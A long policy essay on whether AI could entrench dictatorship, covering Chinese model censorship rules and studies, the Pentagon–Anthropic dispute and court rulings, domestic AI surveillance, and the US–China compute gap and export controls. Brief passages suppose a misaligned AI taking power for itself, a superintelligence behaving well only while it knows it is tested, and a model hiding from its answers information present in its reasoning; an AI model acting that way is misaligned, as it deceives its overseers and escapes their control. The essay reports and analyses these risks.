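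Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to reach superintelligence first, partly because he fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence could last indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues think this fear is reasonable but object, citing Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) also doubt that a country that won the race could count on internal stability.

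Despite this objection, the two countries still differ. The United States has contested elections, independent courts and state governments that the president does not appoint. Its soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution. An American president would have to overcome all of these to gain the power over the state that China's Communist Party already has. But these protections all work through people. Courts have no army, so they rely on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems loyal to the president did those officials' work, a ruling against the president could have no effect.

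A lead over China would do nothing to restrain whoever controlled the American system, though Aschenbrenner treats the country itself as the winner. A crisis with China might even make matters worse, because it would be a good excuse for secrecy and for cutting Congress out.

In China, the armed forces answer to the Communist Party rather than the state, so a system loyal to "institutions" would be loyal to the party. Chinese citizens cannot vote the party out, but the government still depends to some extent on their cooperation. In late 2022, after protests against Covid lockdowns in several cities, the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. The virus was already spreading despite the lockdowns, so the protests may not have been the main cause.

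A superintelligence loyal to Xi alone would free him from needing his senior party colleagues as well as the public. In October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong died, party leaders arrested his widow and three of her allies with the help of the commander of the leadership's bodyguard. Guards who could only obey one person would have made that impossible. Senior party members therefore have a more immediate reason to object to such a superintelligence than most Chinese citizens do.

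### Reasons it might not happen

People may stay economically necessary for longer than Drago and Laine expect. Much skilled work relies on tacit knowledge, which people have learned from experience and never written down. *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's interview with Drago, lists tacit knowledge among the barriers to automation. Robotics also lags behind software, and regulations and unions could slow the replacement of workers. Drago and Laine accept that such barriers exist. They also quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guesses that there is only a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045.

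A similar reply is that people will always prefer a human for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want human teachers, but a state that gains nothing from educated citizens has no incentive to fund the schools. This argument seems weaker for a democracy. American pensioners do little paid work, yet Social Security was the largest item in the federal budget, at $1,384 billion over ten months, according to the Treasury. Pensioners get this money because they earned a claim to it through past work and because they vote. So a state that doesn't need people's labour can still provide for them, as long as their votes still decide who governs. Whether they do depends on preventing coups and on whom the AI obeys. Economic usefulness gives people less protection there, since many dictatorships today need their workers and still repress them.

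Autocrats might also be harmed by trusting their own systems. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because it can move across borders beyond the reach of any security agency and will create many redundant and unhappy citizens. The second point assumes that unhappy citizens could still act against the state, which the automated security force is meant to prevent. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that authoritarian rulers often manipulate information because it takes fewer resources than open repression. A ruler who does this can end up misinformed himself. If people hide what they think and officials report only successes, an AI system that learns from those records will indicate that all is well.

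The more a ruler relies on AI to take power, the less able he is to control the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. This risk gives a rational dictator good reason to hesitate, but one who hesitates too little could leave everyone else with the outcome in the bottom row of the table.

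Developers could build AI that refuses illegal orders. This seems to me the most useful of the proposed defences, because it would restore something like the soldier's power to refuse. But a ruler with access to the model's weights could retrain it until it stopped refusing. Independent experts would also need to inspect it for hidden loyalties. Such an AI would protect people only as well as the law does. In a country where the law forbids criticism of the ruling party, it might help enforce the ban.

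The remaining idea is to spread AI among many holders, so that no leader has a monopoly. Davidson and his co-authors would give several institutions access to the most powerful systems, and Drago and Laine would go further and give ordinary people AI that works for them. Open-weight models already put fairly capable AI in many hands, but their users don't have as much compute as a government. A citizen running a good model on a laptop is in a weak position against a state running a million copies of a better one. Wide access also makes it easier for criminals to misuse a model and harder for anyone to withdraw a dangerous one. The people who worry most about losing control of AI therefore often want to limit it to a few closely guarded projects, but that arrangement would also make a coup easiest.

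## What do governments already require AI systems to do for them?

The US and Chinese governments both already tell developers what their models may output, and both buy AI for their police and armed forces. These choices are some evidence of what they would want from a much more capable system.

### China's rules on what models may say

The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require generative AI to "adhere to the core socialist values". These are twelve ideals that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including democracy, freedom, the rule of law and patriotism. The party decides what the words mean, though few people would object to the list itself. The same article forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

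The final rules were milder than the April 2023 draft, which would have sent every model to a government safety review and threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The final rules require developers to take effective measures rather than achieve perfect results, and they exempt services that aren't offered to the public in China. A ministry or an army laboratory can therefore use a model that has never passed the review.

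A Chinese technical standard of February 2024, TC260-003, set out tests for models before release. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to commercial secrets, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The developer also prepares 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions, because the chatbot has to discuss China's political system acceptably.

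Officials also run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others. An employee of one company said the company failed at first, didn't learn exactly why, and took months to pass.

### How much Chinese models censor

In a study published in February 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, though most of these models were old by the time the study appeared.

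*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for censorship that, unlike a refusal, users can't see. It compared DeepSeek's answers to 646 sensitive prompts with the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. Material on government accountability and on citizens organising themselves often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Something in the model's training caused it to withhold information it had.

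Chinese models differ more than the law would suggest. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored and other models did not, then tested them on QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, mostly about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. This doesn't show that it responded candidly to the other 10,017, because a model can repeat the official line without refusing. But Alibaba had evidently not trained the downloadable model to refuse as DeepSeek had trained R1. A company might add more filters to the chatbot it runs in China.

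American models refuse political questions too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked 14 models, in the six official UN languages, about political figures. DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about Chinese figures more often than questions about others. The public version of Google's Gemini had a clearly higher refusal rate overall, because of its safety filters, and Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Some refusals meant only that the model did not recognise the person. The Chinese models' pattern is more worrying because it protects the users' own rulers from scrutiny and because the state requires it.

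### Facial recognition and protest

China's police were buying AI years before chatbots became popular. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether the police bought facial recognition to control unrest and whether it worked. They matched 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security agencies signed with facial recognition companies. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. Only a quarter of the unrest events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott.

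More unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, led to more purchases. An increase of one standard deviation, about 18 events in a quarter, was associated with 0.2 standard deviations more contracts in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. Some other factor, such as local economic growth, might cause both unrest and purchases, so the researchers also used the weather to estimate the effect of unrest. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may determine whether a particular city has a protest, and there is no other obvious way for the storm to affect police budgets. This method gave a larger estimate, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

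It is harder to tell whether the technology reduces unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues compared how places with different amounts of it responded to weather that favours unrest. Where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather produced about a quarter less unrest. With surveillance cameras as well, the reduction was at least half, but cameras alone had no such effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no detectable effect either, which suggests that the result does not just reflect efficient local government.

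The evidence that police buy more AI after unrest is stronger than the evidence that the AI works. In the simplest version of the second test, the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so a city that bought facial recognition may also have recruited more informers. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

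They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, and more of those they did hire worked at desks. In the two years after its first contract from an area with recent unrest, a firm selling the technology released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many were for commercial customers, and the firm became three times as likely to start exporting. So repression may have helped China's AI industry, at least in facial recognition.

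In later work on exports, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. They found no similar pattern in American AI exports. The buyers' political institutions declined around the time of the purchases, but a government that was already becoming more repressive might have bought the systems for that reason.

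### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed it to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter the model or switch it off after delivery.

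In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, the government can buy Americans' location records from data brokers, and an AI system could combine them with other records into a file on every resident.

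On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make the company provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to the country and the other as essential.

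Amodei refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but not a company's executives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Nobody would want to make that call during a missile attack. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure whether their systems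 will work.

These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but they don't explain the order to every civilian agency or the attempt to cut the company off from every military contractor.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and stretched a law that Congress wrote against sabotage by hostile powers. Michael had called the company an unacceptable threat on 2 March, then written to Amodei two days later that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, in government.

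The ruling protects Anthropic from punishment, but Americans could still be subjected to the uses that Anthropic refused to allow. Lin said the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the Pentagon's other designation, made under a 2018 law. In April it declined to suspend that designation because, MeriTalk reported, it considered a financial risk to one company less important than keeping judges out of the supply of military AI during a war. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think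 the law covered a supplier that enforced its restrictions openly.

At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). This is true of Claude and of the models that replaced it. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of this kind.

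The two rulings are compatible. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for their other customers, but the Pentagon can keep it out of defence contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

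If the September ruling survives, it will weaken one defence against a coup: AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Such systems would do the most good in the armed forces, but the ruling lets the Pentagon treat a model's built-in restrictions as a reason to exclude its maker. The Pentagon would reply that it wants Claude only for lawful purposes, but the people giving the orders would also decide, at least at first, whether those orders were lawful.

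### American rules on political content

The United States has no equivalent of China's pre-release review, but it does set political requirements for the models its government buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order Trump signed in July 2025, directs agencies to buy language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers. The order also describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies in AI, but it names no right-wing ideology. Developers can infer that the government is more likely to complain about left-wing bias than right-wing bias.

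In practice the rules have been milder than the language of Trump's order. The White House budget director, Vought (2025), issued the instructions to agencies in December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found that they read more like the usual terms for a high-risk contract and use the word "woke" only when citing the order's title. They encourage but do not require national security agencies to comply. Hickok (2026) objects that suppliers evaluate their own models and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

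China's rules apply to every chatbot available to its public, while an American company can ignore Trump's order if it doesn't sell to the government. But few large developers would want to lose the government as a customer, and adjusting one model for everyone may be cheaper than maintaining a separate one for the government. The order could therefore affect what ordinary Americans read, even though it doesn't require anything of them or the press.

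### AI surveillance inside the United States

American agencies also use AI to watch people inside the country. In March 2025 the State Department began using it to find foreign students whose social media accounts appeared to show support for Hamas, so that officials could cancel their visas. The next month Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a $30 million contract for a system that helps officers choose people to deport and track them. ICE officers also have a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a person's face with government records. According to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media, people could not decline a scan, and the government would keep the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

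Most of these tools are for immigration enforcement, so they do not amount to the mass surveillance of Americans that Anthropic refused to support. But an officer cannot know whether a stranger is a citizen before scanning him, and a system that searches students' posts could search anyone's.

Local police have used facial recognition for longer, sometimes badly. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024, more than four years after the arrest, the city agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone. The agreement applies only to Detroit.

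### Where the checks held and where they failed

| Check | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | They have ruled against the president and the police, often late. | They have ruled against companies, but they answer to the party. |
| Press | Journalists published internal documents and details of the Anthropic talks. | The party controls the media, although censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone. |
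| Elections | Voters can replace the president and Congress. | Voters cannot replace the party. |
| A company's freedom to refuse | Anthropic refused and stayed in business. | A 2017 law obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services. |

China does limit how companies use facial data. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete a visitor's facial data after he sued over its new entry system. Rules that took effect in June 2025 stop businesses from making facial recognition the only way to prove identity if another method would work. But the same rules allow cameras in public places for public security, which is the purpose that Beraja and colleagues studied.

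Chinese companies have little room to refuse the state. After Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in October 2020, the government stopped his finance company's share sale and he disappeared from public view for about three months, which Beraja and colleagues describe as detention. In the US, Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor was also a warning to other companies, but a judge suspended it within a month.

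The American checks worked better for Anthropic than for the people it said it was trying to protect, because one company's refusal is a weak check when its rivals will take the contract. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

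Congress did little in either dispute. Trump and his officials made the important decisions through orders, contracts and powers they had under older laws. Only legislation could turn Anthropic's two limits into rules for every supplier and for the Pentagon. Without legislation, the limits depend on what the president's appointees will accept and on who runs each AI company.

### How far this applies to superintelligence

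These cases are better evidence about governments than about superintelligence. Officials in both countries objected to models that might not say or do what they wanted. They would probably demand more of a superintelligence, because they would gain more from its obedience and have more to fear if it refused.

It is unclear whether governments could get that obedience. A model can pass China's test while answering one in twenty of the questions it should refuse. That failure rate is tolerable in a chatbot, but it would be disastrous if a system commanding an army disobeyed one order in twenty. A superintelligence might also recognise the test and behave well only until it was over.

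In February 2025 the American company Perplexity removed some refusals from DeepSeek's R1 model by retraining it to answer questions that DeepSeek had trained it to avoid.

Facial recognition is only a partial guide, because it identifies people but officers still decide whom to arrest. The fall in police hiring is a small step towards a government that needs fewer people to enforce its orders, but it does not show that a government could manage without them.

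The dispute with Anthropic might also have gone differently if Claude had been a superintelligence. The Pentagon could drop Claude because other companies sold comparable models. If one company had the only superintelligence, the government could not turn to a rival, and using the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do, would look much more attractive than a ban. He never carried out that threat, so neither court had to decide whether the law lets a president take control of a model from the company that built it.

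## How close is the contest, and is China trying to build superintelligence first?

The best Chinese AI models are some months behind the best American ones, and China has perhaps a seventh to a ninth as much computing power as the United States. Chinese companies clearly want to catch up, but it is much less clear that the Chinese government wants to build superintelligence first.

### How far behind Chinese models are

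Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in time. If an American model first reaches some score in January and no Chinese model matches it until August, China is seven months behind. The research group Epoch AI used an index built from many benchmarks and found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with delays ranging from four to fourteen months.

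More recent estimates fall on both sides of that average. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, uses figures up to April 2026 to put China's lag at two to three months. In November, the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Both could have been right at the time, because several strong Chinese models came out around the Lunar New Year. American companies have released much better ones since. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also says Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

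The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. The best American model beat them on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. The center is not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad. Every model in the test is also now old.

All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a system it had not released. The real American lead could therefore be longer than the measured one, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally good systems.

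Chinese models do better on price. Graylin reports that those released around the New Year were within a few percent of the leading American models, at about a tenth of the price. In April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. This is good evidence that they offer value for money, but weaker evidence of their capability, because developers with a simple task often choose a cheap model over the best one.

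### Chips, data centres, electricity and money

The usual unit for comparing computing power is the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Somala and Bye (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026) estimate that Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100 and a seventh that of Nvidia's current B300. They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year and Nvidia about 6 million. With a quarter of the chips, each a seventh as powerful, Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

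Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, because it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Somala and Bye do not expect China to make its own until after 2030. To compensate, Huawei plans to wire 8,192 chips into one system, where Nvidia connects 72, although chips that are further apart in Huawei's system communicate more slowly. It also plans to stack layers of circuits from 2030. Nvidia will reportedly do the same two years earlier, with better layers.

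Another constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds AI chips data fast enough to keep them running. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's computing output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would reach only about 11%.

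The two countries' largest data centres differ nearly as much. Epoch AI bought satellite photographs of a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, for *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on the roofs and estimated how much heat they could remove, which shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, 286 megawatts in total, and three of them were running. One photograph showed water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed fans blurred by motion.

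Cottier and Bye then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips Horinger probably contains. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee. Only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

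These conversions are rough. Cottier and Bye rate the 910C at 0.76 of an H100, while Somala and Bye rate the newer 950 at 0.5, probably because the two estimates are based on different kinds of arithmetic. But no reasonable conversion would close a 14-fold or 25-fold gap.

The American lead in total available computing power is smaller than its lead in chip production. Wang puts it at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at about nine to one. The gap is narrower because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, which they have bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. Nvidia also sells to the whole world, so not all of its output adds to the American total.

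China leads in electricity, as Musk pointed out, and Graylin says it adds more capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Cheap power lets Huawei run less efficient chips but does not increase its chip supply.

The United States spends far more on AI than China. Graylin puts American technology companies' commitments to AI at over $800 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. That is about double what the four biggest spenders spent in 2025 but close to the industry's plans for 2026. Alibaba's main commitment, announced in February 2025, was 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and the company has since raised it.

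### Why the models are closer than the computers

China could stay close to the US with much less compute. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, and China's compute triples every year. After one year, China could do what would have taken nine times its compute the year before. If it had a ninth of the US's compute, it would be only twelve months behind, even without copying anything.

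Copying shortens the delay further. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) give the example of OpenAI's o1 in their Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real*. o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but its release showed the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

Chinese companies also use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Graylin replies that nearly all laboratories distil, that American ones distil from each other, and that China's researchers publish over 40% of the world's AI papers. He is probably right that distillation does not explain most of China's progress, but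 it could explain some of the last few months of catching up, because imitating a rival's answers costs less than working out how to produce them.

The US compute lead matters more once a model is finished. A company trains a model once but may run millions of copies, and each copy needs chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument when it predicted that Chinese models would catch up that year. The prediction was wrong by Epoch AI's measure, but the argument does not depend on it. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

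Compute also speeds up research, because a laboratory with more chips can try more ideas at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. It would grow if AI systems took over more of the research, since the number of researchers would then depend on the number of chips.

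### How export controls work

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, but US export controls still apply to them. A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to send certain American products to China. The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to products made abroad with American technology or software, which includes nearly every advanced chip. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a licence.

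The rules cover the chips, the memory that goes with them and the machines that make both. The machines matter most in the long run, because a country that has them can make its own chips. The rules have always been aimed at AI, as CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, and some experts expect the largest training runs to need millions by 2030.

The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022, covering chips that were very fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as quickly as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange criterion, so the H800 needed a licence too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated much more slowly but had good memory. In December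 2024 BIS restricted the memory as well.

The Trump administration has changed direction on chip exports several times. It abandoned Biden's last major rule, a worldwide licensing system, in May 2025. It stopped sales of the H20 to China that April and allowed them again in July, by which time Beijing was discouraging companies from buying it. After meeting Xi in late 2025, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far better chip. BIS changed its policy to match in January 2026.

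Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first ones arrived in August, when Beijing gave ByteDance and Tencent import licences. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). So by then the Chinese government was limiting sales that the American government had approved.

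In November a committee of the House of Representatives published records showing that between December 2025 and May 2026 BIS had licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The committee named four of the Chinese buyers, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to China's military (Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026)).

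Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and similar products to China in the three months to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or less than a tenth of the number approved. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

### The November 2026 rule

Until this autumn, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy, for example by paying for time on Nvidia chips in a data centre outside China, such as one in Malaysia. BIS began mapping these arrangements in the summer, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to them (Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

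On 15 November, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, BIS (2026) announced a rule to curb China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. One specialist told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

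The rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the combined rating of about 760 H100s. That is less than 1% of what Huawei has at Horinger. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

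The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, countries from which BIS thinks smugglers might pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt. A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms in the region to the Entity List. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the department had delayed that step for months. It acted after allegations about an affair with a Megaspeed executive had led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive.

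American AI companies acted against distillation in the same month. Parekh (2026) concludes in the industry newsletter *AI* that China's laboratories had stayed close with the help of smuggled chips, rented chips and the output of American models, and were now losing access to all three at once. It won't be clear until some time in 2027 how much the laboratories relied on these sources, because models trained on rented chips are still coming out.

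### Do the controls slow China down or push it to make its own chips?

People in China's AI industry say that the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026, several leading figures played down the idea that China would soon overtake the United States (eWeek (2026), in *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*). They have some reason to exaggerate if they want Washington to relax the rules or Beijing to help them. But the shortage also shows in what companies do. Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

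Graylin argues that the controls have backfired by forcing China to develop alternatives and to use its chips more efficiently. Some of this is plainly true, since DeepSeek and Zhipu now adapt their models to Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats that claim as unverified. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*), but Huawei's production figures do not support that.

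China would have tried to make its own chips even without the US export controls. It set up a national fund to do this in 2014, eight years before the controls began. The controls gave Huawei more customers, because Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia had to buy from it instead.

Jensen Huang made the related argument that selling American chips to China will keep Chinese developers reliant on them. This is less convincing while Huawei sells every chip it makes, because an H200 sent to China then adds to the country's compute without taking business from Huawei. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it worries about losing demand for Chinese chips in later years, when they may be more plentiful.

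Rhodium Group has estimated how the ratio of American to Chinese compute would change under two American policies. In one, Trump lets Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, he cancels the H200 licences and enforces the rules on renting and smuggling.

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
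|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent through American companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls, well enforced | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Graylin's objection is strongest if strict controls are the only reason China's chip production grows quickly. Even then, the table gives a ratio of 5 to 1 in 2030 both under strict controls with fast Chinese growth and under the looser policy with slow Chinese growth. The United States would have the same lead in 2030 under either policy, but strict controls would give it a much larger lead until then.

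The objection gets stronger after 2030. In the first case China would own a successful chip industry that Washington could no longer restrict, while in the second it would still be renting American chips. Which policy is better for the United States depends on when the lead matters. According to Rhodium Group, one camp, which includes Anthropic, believes that AI may soon build its own successors without human help, and that a lead in compute when that happens could be decisive. Huang's camp expects AI to improve more gradually. If Huang is right, there is less reason to give up influence in the 2030s for a larger lead in 2027.

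The estimates also assume that the government enforces its rules. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely course is somewhere between the two policies, because Trump fears Chinese retaliation and keeps changing which advisers he listens to.

### What Chinese leaders and companies say they want

The clearest official call to race for AGI came from a US congressional commission, which in 2024 proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission only advises Congress, which has not set up such a programme. No Chinese government body is known to have published anything similar.

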